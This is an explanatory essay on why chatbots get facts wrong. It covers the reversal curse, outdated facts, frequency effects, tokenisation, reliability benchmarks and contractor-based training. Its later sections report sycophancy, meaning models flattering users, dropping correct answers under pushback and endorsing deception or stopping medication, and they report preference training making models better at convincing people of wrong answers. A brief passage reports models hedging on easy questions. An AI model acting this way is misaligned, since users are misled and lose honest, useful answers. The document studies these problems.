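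Whether a model can recall a fact can also depend on the order in which the fact was stated. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model that has learned "A is B" may not be able to say that B is A, which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed Abyssal Melodies, the models were no more likely to produce Hawthorne's name than a random one.

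The loss function accounts for this. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises

p(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

whereas the reversed question depends on

p(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is)

and the second probability has no part in the loss for that sentence. A model learns it only if other text runs in that direction, or if training happens to form a link that works both ways. Plenty of people write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother, but very few write about his mother and mention him.

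The reversal curse should be weaker in current models. They train on more text, which states more facts in both orders. They can also write out intermediate steps before answering. For example, a model can list actors who might fit, recall each one's mother, and check for a match, though this fails if the list omits the right actor. The Cruise example is no longer a good test, because many articles about the curse now give the answer. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can reverse a statement in its context window, so the curse affects only facts recalled from training. The facts still at risk are those that appear only a few times in the training text, always in the same order. A local newspaper may mention a school and then name its head, so a model is more likely to answer "Who is the head of this school?" correctly than "What does this person do?"

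### Facts a model has but does not use

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA to tell whether a model lacks a fact or has it but fails to use it. In the first part, each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. A simple example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as answers. The answer is Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because so much text links him with special relativity. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately, to check whether the model knew them.

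GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, in eight configurations, answered 2,925 of these questions without search. Error rates ran from 2.5% to 37% when the question gave only the candidates' names and left the model to recall the rest. In many of the failures, the model had answered the separate questions correctly.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the frequency of associations in the training text. In simplified form, they derive

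P(tempting answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (f_tempting / f_right) × (c_tempting / c_right)

where f is how often an association appears in training and c is how firmly it leads to its answer. If the tempting association is 50 times as common and the two are equally firm, the model should choose the tempting answer about 98% of the time or more. The derivation assumes that the wording of the question does nothing to favor one association over the other, which comes close to assuming the result. Hu and colleagues accept that this breaks down when a model has often seen both cues together in training. An error rate of 2.5% on questions built as traps suggests that, for the best models, it usually does break down.

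The second part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices. In the motivating example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Across all 500 questions, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions are designed to tempt models into wrong answers, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary requests. They do show that a model can get a question wrong even when it clearly has the relevant knowledge.

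Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and add a fact they should have left out. Wang and Song gave the three models short texts about ordinary people who shared a celebrity's name, with instructions to record only what the text stated or clearly implied. One text said only that the person had joined a community choir and practised every evening. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for a made-up name, and the celebrity's age 15 points more often. Nearly all of these additions (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have caught almost none of them. When the text contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity, for instance by calling the person a plumber from Winnipeg, all three followed the text. Replacing the name with a placeholder stopped the additions.

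A model can also fail to give a fact stored in its weights because of what a user said earlier in the chat. Dutta and colleagues started with questions a model had answered correctly, had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer until the model accepted it, and then asked again. The small Llama model gave the right answer in 16 of 46 cases when it had the whole conversation in its context window, and in 42 of the 46 when the researchers cut the history down to the original question and a neutral reply.

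But starting a new chat isn't a general fix. The other small models showed no reliable difference. Six larger or hosted models had adopted a wrong answer in 87 cases. They later gave the right answer in 79 of those cases when the conversation continued and in 75 when it started fresh. They gave only 57 right answers when the question was reworded and asked after five unrelated exchanges. Either the wording or the delay could be responsible, but a model that answers one phrasing correctly can evidently still get another wrong.

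### Facts that have changed

A model can learn a fact correctly and still be wrong because the fact has since changed. Changes after the training cutoff are missing from the weights, and changes shortly before it may appear in far fewer documents than the older information. If 900 documents give an old fee and 100 give the new one, a base model will usually produce the old one, unless dates or other clues in the text help it tell the two apart. A large number of documents is a good sign for stable facts, but when a fact has recently changed, it can make the outdated answer more likely.

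Chatbots have given many outdated answers about political rules and public services. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, a chatbot said parties typically had to declare donations above £7,500, but the threshold had risen to £11,180 the previous November. When the consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT about tracing lost pensions, it recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

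Later research may overturn a medical finding that still appears on thousands of older pages. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) drew 16,501 questions from systematic reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question. For 512 of them, about 3%, the verdict had changed. All eight models they tested reproduced outdated knowledge to some extent. A patient cannot tell from a model's answer whether the question is one of those whose verdict has changed.

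Tests of factual accuracy also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their items were outdated. A model gets the point on these items by giving the old answer instead of the current one, so a high score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model is accurate about facts that change.

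In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a test closer to everyday use. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its fact-checkers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented old figures as current or missed a change in policy. Such figures can come from the model's weights or from an old page that a search tool has found.

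Several chatbots also gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Prescription charges show how this can happen. Patients in England pay for many prescriptions, but prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most people in the UK live in England, so most British text about prescriptions probably describes the English rule, often without naming England. The most likely continuation is then "Patients pay a charge", which is wrong for a reader in Wales.

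The daily repetition matters because a chatbot that samples between an old figure and a new one can be wrong one day and right the next, and a user who asks once sees only one of these answers. The Open Data Institute found a related problem when it tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions and answers generated from the UK government's website. High variance and "long tails" in the results undermined trust, although small and open models could compete with large commercial ones.

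### From a capital city to a parish clerk

The evidence on frequency, wording and change suggests a rough ranking of questions by how reliably a leading chatbot answers them without search. The ranking is an inference, and nobody has tested these questions as a set.

1. *What is the capital of France?* Countless documents agree, in every wording and in both directions, and the answer is not about to change. An error would be remarkable.

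2. *In what city was Dante born?* Fewer documents give the answer, but there are still a great many, and they have agreed for centuries.

3. *Who directed this popular film from the 1990s?* The title offers no clue, so the model has to have learned the name. Reviews, cast lists and interviews will have supplied it many times over.

4. *Should healthy older people take aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack?* Doctors once recommended this widely and later evidence turned against it. The reversal got a lot of coverage, so a current model probably has it, but much of the older advice is still online. A quieter reversal would belong lower down.

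5. *Which actor's mother had this name?* For an actor of middling fame, most text runs from the actor to the mother. The model may answer the question easily the other way round and fail this one.

6. *How much does a prescription cost in the UK?* The subject is common, which makes a fluent answer certain. The amount can change from year to year, though, and the charge applies only in England.

7. *Who directed this forgotten film from the 1970s?* A few database entries, many of them copies of one another, may be all there is. Larger models get more of these right than GPT-3 did, but many will still be guesses.

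8. *When is this little-known academic's birthday?* This is the kind of fact that the singleton rate describes, so a model that doesn't abstain will probably make up a date.

9. *In which years did this parish council's clerk take office and leave, in the 1980s?* The record may exist only in paper minutes. The model has seen many such terms of office and can easily produce two years a believable distance apart. Even with a one-in-ten chance of getting each year right independently, it would get both right one time in a hundred.

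## Why can a model solve hard problems and still fail easy ones?

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In the same year, models from several companies failed to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

It would be very strange for a person to solve hard problems and fail easy ones. People learn to count long before they learn advanced mathematics, so anyone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly count. Exams for people depend on that order, since an examiner who sees a candidate solve a hard problem doesn't go back and test the easy ones.

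Models acquire skills in a different order than people do. Their training text contains many worked mathematics problems, and training on checkable answers gives them more practice. But people seldom write down how many mugs in a photograph lack steam, because anyone looking at it can see for themselves. How often something appears in the training text affects both which tasks a model does well and which facts it can recall.

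### Likely answers and unlikely ones

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying a model through the problem it was trained to solve. Autoregression means next-token prediction. The paper compares the lasting effects of this training to human back pain, which people get from walking on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four. A model that learned to predict web text and is now used for other tasks might similarly have weaknesses that come from its original training.

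They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common in its training text, when the correct output is probable text, and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

One such task is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "bus" becomes "ohf". Decoding is mechanical, and a child with a pencil can do it for any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence, but only 13% when it was a low-probability one. McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks, and other results for GPT-4 went the same way:

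| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable version | Accuracy, rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | the correct output | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the correct output | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | which variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 also did well with a shift of 13 and badly with a shift of 12. The two are equally hard, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text. In another example, it could count 30 items but miscounted 29, a number that people write much less often.

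Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, shows how probability can get into a mechanical task:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of English. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor can't change the result. A model that decodes a little unreliably gives some wrong answers a small positive fit. Suppose the message is "They waited for the bun" and, using invented numbers, "bun" fits the coded letters 10 times as well as "bus", but "bus" is 200 times as likely after "They waited for the". The model will then favor "bus" by 20 to 1. If the message had ended in "bus", both factors would have favored the right answer. Errors of this kind therefore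 tend to look more normal than the truth, so a reader who scans the output for anything odd will miss them.

The GPT-4 results are now dated, and even at the time people sometimes read too much into them. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected models to struggle with. They mostly used plain requests, although they knew that asking a model to reason step by step could raise accuracy considerably. They claimed that some tasks are harder than others for a model, and explicitly did not claim that models can't do them. They left the effects of later training for future work.

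Later in 2024, the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate on probable tasks and examples than on improbable ones, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on the probable ones. A current chatbot that can run code can instead decode any shift cipher with a few lines of code.

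Familiar wording seems to help newer models too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The study attributes the drop to models having seen the original questions, and its conservative test found that 13.8% of them had leaked into training text. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the broad category with the most leakage was science and mathematics, which doesn't include law or ethics. Rewording a legal question can also slightly change its meaning, which could account for some of the drop.

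### Letters inside tokens

Some easy tasks are hard for a model because of the form of its input. In GPT-4's vocabulary, "strawberry" at the start of a text is three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives each token as an entry number rather than as letters, and the program uses that number to look up a long list of values learned in training. The entry number for "berry" doesn't show that the word contains two r's.

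A model can still learn spelling, but only indirectly, from text that spells words out, such as spelling lists, crossword answers and explanations of typing errors. This explains why chatbots that could write a decent sonnet used to say that "strawberry" has two r's. A person can easily answer by looking at the letters on the page, but for the model the question was closer to one about a fact that few people had written down.

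Letter counting is now mostly solved. A model that first writes the word as "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" puts each letter into its context window as a separate token, which it can then count one at a time. Models trained to reason routinely spell words out this way, and those with a code tool can have a program count. A small model that answers at once may still miscount.

### Humanity's First Exam

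Many people learned of the strawberry problem from social media posts. Starting from similar posts, Google DeepMind researchers built a benchmark of easy questions, which they released on 24 November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity’s First Exam* that most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do and so don't show how often it fails at simple things.

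The exam has 544 prompts covering 20 basic abilities, such as simple arithmetic, counting objects and following formatting instructions. The prompts are in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue).

The researchers kept an original question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam is therefore a collection of known weak spots, and it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. However, the researchers found those weak spots in May and June 2026 with older models than most of those at the top of the results.

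They ran 18 models, without web search or code, and sampled six answers to each prompt. The scores differ in how much repetition they demand:

| Score | What the model has to do | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Answer a prompt correctly in a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| family pass@4 | Succeed on a family at least once in repeated attempts | 100% |
| family pass⁴ | Answer all four prompts in a family correctly, four times each | 80.5% to 92.4% |

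The last score requires 16 right answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The score builds on a measure by Yao and colleagues (2024) that estimates the chance of k successes in a row. If a model gets c answers right in n recorded attempts, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four attempts in a row, a prompt with five right answers out of six scores 5/15, or one third, compared with 1 if all six were right.

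OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strictest score. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 80.5% on the strictest score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%. The weakest model scored only 18.6%, yet it could solve 98.5% or more of the families at least once. It clearly has the abilities the exam covers, but nobody should rely on it to use them every time.

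People also get some of these questions wrong. An original question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, and Faisal puts the raters' average at 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher. Because the raters' average comes from single attempts, it doesn't measure how consistent people are, so we can't tell from the exam whether a careful person would beat GPT-6.2 Astra over 16 answers.

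Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Pictures appear in 316 of the exam's 544 prompts. Even allowing for that, a prompt with a picture produced, on average, at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers as a prompt with text alone. Text prompts still produced a fair number of the errors.

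Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. A plausible reason is that a model typically receives a picture as lists of numbers for small patches of it, and these may leave out details such as which mug the steam is rising from. More reasoning can't recover a missing detail. The problem with letters is similar, but a model can write out the letters of "strawberry" and work from them, and it has no equally simple way to write out a photograph. The exam's results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

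### One success and twenty repetitions

A 98% success rate is close to perfect for a single question, but the chance of getting every question right falls as the number of questions grows. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | All of 4 succeed | All of 20 succeed | All of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
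| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |
| 98% | 92% | 67% | 13% |
| 80% | 41% | 1% | almost 0% |

The same arithmetic applies to a job with many steps, if one uncorrected error spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will fail a 35-step job slightly more often than it succeeds. At 96%, the same is true of a 17-step job.

The exam results show that real attempts are not independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering correctly on every attempt at every prompt, it would get all 16 answers right for about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so for 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on some prompts that it fails repeatedly, while it practically never fails many others.

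This clustering helps a user who repeats the same input, but not one who repeats the same task on new inputs. Suppose a bookkeeper has a chatbot read the totals from invoices, and the model always misreads 2% of them because of their layout and always reads the rest correctly. One correct reading shows that the model will read that invoice correctly every time, but not that it will read the next twenty correctly, and those are the ones the bookkeeper needs. The chance that none of them has a troublesome layout is 0.98²⁰, which is 67% again.

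A single success is weak evidence of a chatbot's success rate, though people readily take it as a sign that the chatbot can do the job. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks it equally likely that the model reads 98% of invoices correctly or only 80%. One success raises the probability of 98% accuracy only from 50% to 55%, because a model that is right 80% of the time will usually pass one trial too. Twenty straight successes on different invoices would raise it to 98%. A failure on the first invoice would cut it from 50% to 9%, so an early error deserves far more attention than an early success.

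Showing that a model is very reliable takes more patience than most users have. To rule out an error rate of 2% or more with the usual 95% confidence, the bookkeeper would need 149 correct readings in a row, on invoices picked at random from those the model will later have to read.

A user with time for only a few trials can learn more by choosing awkward cases. On most invoices the total is the largest number on the page, so a model that picked the largest number would pass an ordinary trial. It would fail on an invoice where the customer has already paid a deposit and owes less than the sum printed above.

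## What does training by human contractors do to accuracy?

Most of the errors described so far come from pretraining. But a finished chatbot has also learned from contractors, who wrote answers for it to imitate and judged its own answers. In the best-documented case, their work roughly halved how often the model invented information. Contractors also rewarded some habits that make errors harder to notice.

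### The contractors behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found their roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. A screening test measured, among other things, how often applicants agreed with the researchers about which answers were better. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

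The example answers were short. Half of the answers to prompts that contractors wrote had 18 tokens or fewer, about a sentence. Together, the example answers totaled roughly 600,000 tokens, fewer than Karpathy's small GPT-2 reproduction processed in a single update.

There were more comparisons. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model learned from between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

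Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers on an earlier project about summaries had agreed equally often, so carelessness is probably not the main reason the contractors disagreed. If all pairs were equally hard and contractors judged independently, each would pick the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Roughly one judgment in six would then favor the less popular answer. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so nobody would have noticed most of these minority choices.

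OpenAI told contractors producing training data to put helpfulness to the user first, ahead of truthfulness. When they evaluated the finished models, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers left for later work the harder problem of when a model should refuse to help.

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained by human contractors, was more accurate than the original. On tasks where the answer should use only what the user supplied, such as summaries, GPT-3 added unsupported information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

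Preference training may not have caused the drop in invented information. Huyen (2023) pointed out that the version OpenAI had fine-tuned only on example answers invented less than InstructGPT did. Yet contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time when comparing the two.

InstructGPT also gave hedged answers to easy questions. When the researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect that the contractors, whom OpenAI had told to reward humility, trained the model to hedge even when the question was easy.

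### Who does the work now

By 2026, AI companies were recruiting lawyers, doctors, bankers and poets to train models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another, so a company's claim that experts trained its model could mean many things.

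The tasks have changed too, as the journalist Josh Dzieza described in a feature for The Verge, which 凤凰网 also published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Chatbots that had learned from ratings were good at sounding clever but often too unreliable to be useful, except in software, where answers can be checked. No program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies paid professionals to write detailed marking schemes, called rubrics. One contractor, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined several hundred people who spent hours on each task, writing a question a user might ask, an ideal answer, and a list of everything that made the answer ideal.

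Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam. A rubric for lease summaries might require each one to state the notice period and who pays for repairs. Another model can then use the rubric to mark thousands of answers, which no lawyer would have time to do. But it will miss any errors that the rubric's author didn't think of.

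Models have also taken over some of the judging. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers against written principles. Models can be very consistent at narrow marking tasks. In an experiment in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), two models labelled which position each chatbot reply had taken, and they agreed on at least 95.7% of replies. Three human annotators who did not see the models' labels matched the models' consensus on 118 of 120 test items. But identifying the position a reply takes is much easier than judging which of two replies is better.

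Outsiders know little about how companies combine these sources of judgment. Contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and Katya's managers only ever called the company whose model she was training "the client". People outside a company usually can't tell whether a doctor, a generalist or another model approved the kind of medical answer its chatbot gives.

### Is a chatbot an average data labeler?

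In November 2024, Karpathy argued that people have an inflated idea of what it means to ask an AI something. In a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that they are really asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, he said that a chatbot's list of the top ten sights in Amsterdam imitates lists that these labelers, who are contractors, wrote for similar questions. He also said that someone who wants advice on running a government might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 to research it for half an hour, using a 100-page manual on how to answer.

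Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining rather than from contractors. InstructGPT's example answers came to 600,000 tokens, far too few to cover what it could do. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, yet it could write a story in French about a frog who wants to travel to ancient Greece. It had learned French in pretraining, and contractors had taught it to carry out requests. *Gradual Learning* (2024) surveys research suggesting that, during fine-tuning, models mostly pick up the style of the example answers and few new facts.

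Training on checkable answers can also reward attempts that no contractor could have written. GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems that are far too hard for the average contractor.

Even preference training can make a model better at writing answers than the people who judge it, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. If a model's answers vary in quality at random, the best of nine is on average better than 90% of what the model writes. Contractors who can reliably pick out the best answer can therefore train the model to write better answers than they could write themselves.

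Karpathy himself conceded that companies hire physicians and leading mathematicians for specialised questions, and that a model may still lack the knowledge to answer as they would. His description works best for tone and for questions of judgment. When a user asks about tax policy and a chatbot replies "this is a debated question", it is following a convention that a company wrote into its contractors' instructions. No test suite can show that a different reply would have been better. On such questions, the user gets something close to what the company asked its contractors to approve, whatever their expertise.

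### Example answers that teach guessing

A contractor can make a model less accurate by writing example answers that contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. Suppose she looks up the year an obscure poet was born and puts it in an example answer. If the model learned nothing about this poet in pretraining, it gives that year a low probability, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the year more probable. Thousands of such examples have different poets and different years, but they all give a precise, confident answer to a question about someone unfamiliar. The model can learn to answer this way without learning the facts. John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's creators, made this argument in a 2023 talk.

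*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested whether teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more. The researchers identified which factual questions a model could already answer, then fine-tuned it on sets of questions and answers with different shares of facts it didn't know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly, and it became worse at answering questions it could answer before fine-tuning.

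The experiment used short factual questions, but a contractor's typical example answer is an explanation or a letter, which mixes facts that are new to the model with much that it has already learned. It is therefore hard to say how much of a commercial chatbot's guessing started this way. Later work does support the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study which found that when a fine-tuned model was given a question it couldn't answer, its reply imitated the replies paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

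That finding also suggests a remedy, which is to write "I don't know" in those replies. Karpathy describes in his lecture how Meta did this for Llama 3. The developers questioned the model about documents from its training text, noted what it repeatedly got wrong, and added example answers in which it admitted it didn't know those things. Contractors can't do this from their own knowledge, because they can't see what the model has learned.

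### Answers that sound right

Contractors can reward accuracy only when they can recognise it, and their working conditions often make this difficult. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. In December 2024, Google stopped allowing some of the contractors who rated its Gemini models to do this, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025), which summarises a Guardian investigation. One contractor told the Guardian they were pressed to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

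Guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, told contractors to judge answers from what they knew or a quick web search. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the guidelines: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug.

Even if no contractor is dishonest or lazy, a reward model can learn to prefer wrong answers when too few contractors check the facts. As an invented example, suppose contractors compare a correct answer with a wrong one that is better written. Those who check the facts choose the correct answer 95% of the time, and those who don't choose it 40% of the time. If 30% of contractors check, the correct answer wins 56.5% of comparisons. If only 10% check, it wins 45.5%, so the reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score. This happens whenever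 fewer than about 18% check. Training then shifts the language model toward whatever scores higher, so a slight preference among contractors can become a strong tendency in the model.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After preference training, the model was better at convincing these people that its answers were right, but its answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the passages and 18% for the programs.

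More training against the same judgments can make this worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on preference training, says that as a model's reward-model score rises, the real quality of its answers typically improves at first and then declines. InstructGPT's penalty for straying was meant to limit this decline.

Google disputes that its contractors' ratings have this kind of influence. In a statement reported by Android Authority, it said that contractors also assess style and format, and that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. If so, ratings from unqualified contractors would distort Google's measure of Gemini's accuracy before they affected the model itself. Preference training can also weaken the link between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right, which makes confidence a less reliable clue for users.

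### Agreement with the user

People tend to like being agreed with, so a model trained on their approval may learn to agree at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues documented it in five chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The chatbots gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. The researchers also found that, in data developers used for preference training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

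The problem appeared on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users had liked the new version in trials before the release. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release checks and went ahead.

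Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving someone. In controlled experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better and were more willing to use it again. Users' satisfaction with advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good, and a company that trains its models on user satisfaction has a commercial reason not to reduce flattery.

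Contractors are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Huang and Cai looked for it in 741 saved versions of their 30 models, from early pretraining to release. In one test, the user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers insert a verdict that this was wrong, the user replies that it was acceptable, and the model judges again. Most of the models already tended to give way before fine-tuning or preference training began. In one OLMo-3 model, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. After another 2,000 training steps on a mix that included instructions, it raised the chance by 59 points. Later training increased this effect in some models and reduced it in others, typically by about 11 points.

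These results count against the idea that sycophancy begins with preference training, but contractors may still contribute to it. Text with instructions and replies often includes the output of earlier chatbots, which could pass on habits that contractors had rewarded in those models. Huang and Cai also found that later training largely determines which scenarios make a model sycophantic, so two chatbots built from the same base model can fail in different scenarios.

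Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether models are seeking approval at all. They added a false claim to multiple-choice questions that four leading models could answer. The models followed the claim when it came from the user, and more often when it came from an apparently credible source such as a reference work. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. On this account, models give too much weight to whatever is in their context window, including the user's opinion.

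The two explanations are compatible to some extent, since preference training could have taught models to give users' claims so much weight. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The more important result for users may be the trade-off that a model that resists a mistaken user may also resist a good correction. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%.

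### Where an outside view is needed

Sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. Yang and colleagues asked eight current models 200 questions with extended reasoning switched off. The user first asked each question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer three times. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing that answer, excluding those where it endorsed the answer from the start.

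| What the user pushed | Model agreed in the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes many clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models conceded mostly when they couldn't solve the puzzle anyway. They did so in 35.5% of those conversations, compared with 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve. When two of the models were run again with maximum reasoning, neither conceded on any puzzle. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition.

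More reasoning can't settle a personal choice in the same way. A model that agrees with the user's choice isn't necessarily wrong, because either option may be reasonable. But a user learns very little from hearing "yes, leave the job" from a model that endorses most choices. The same is true of feedback on the user's own work. If a chatbot praises 90% of good drafts and 75% of poor ones, praise should raise the user's confidence that a draft is good from 50% to only about 55%.

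Choosing a chatbot with a low sycophancy score only partly solves the problem. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models on moral scenarios and found that the models that changed their verdicts most in response to a user's opinion were often not the ones that changed most in response to a simple challenge. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Effects were far larger on questions where a model's answers were already divided, and people are most likely to want advice on those questions.

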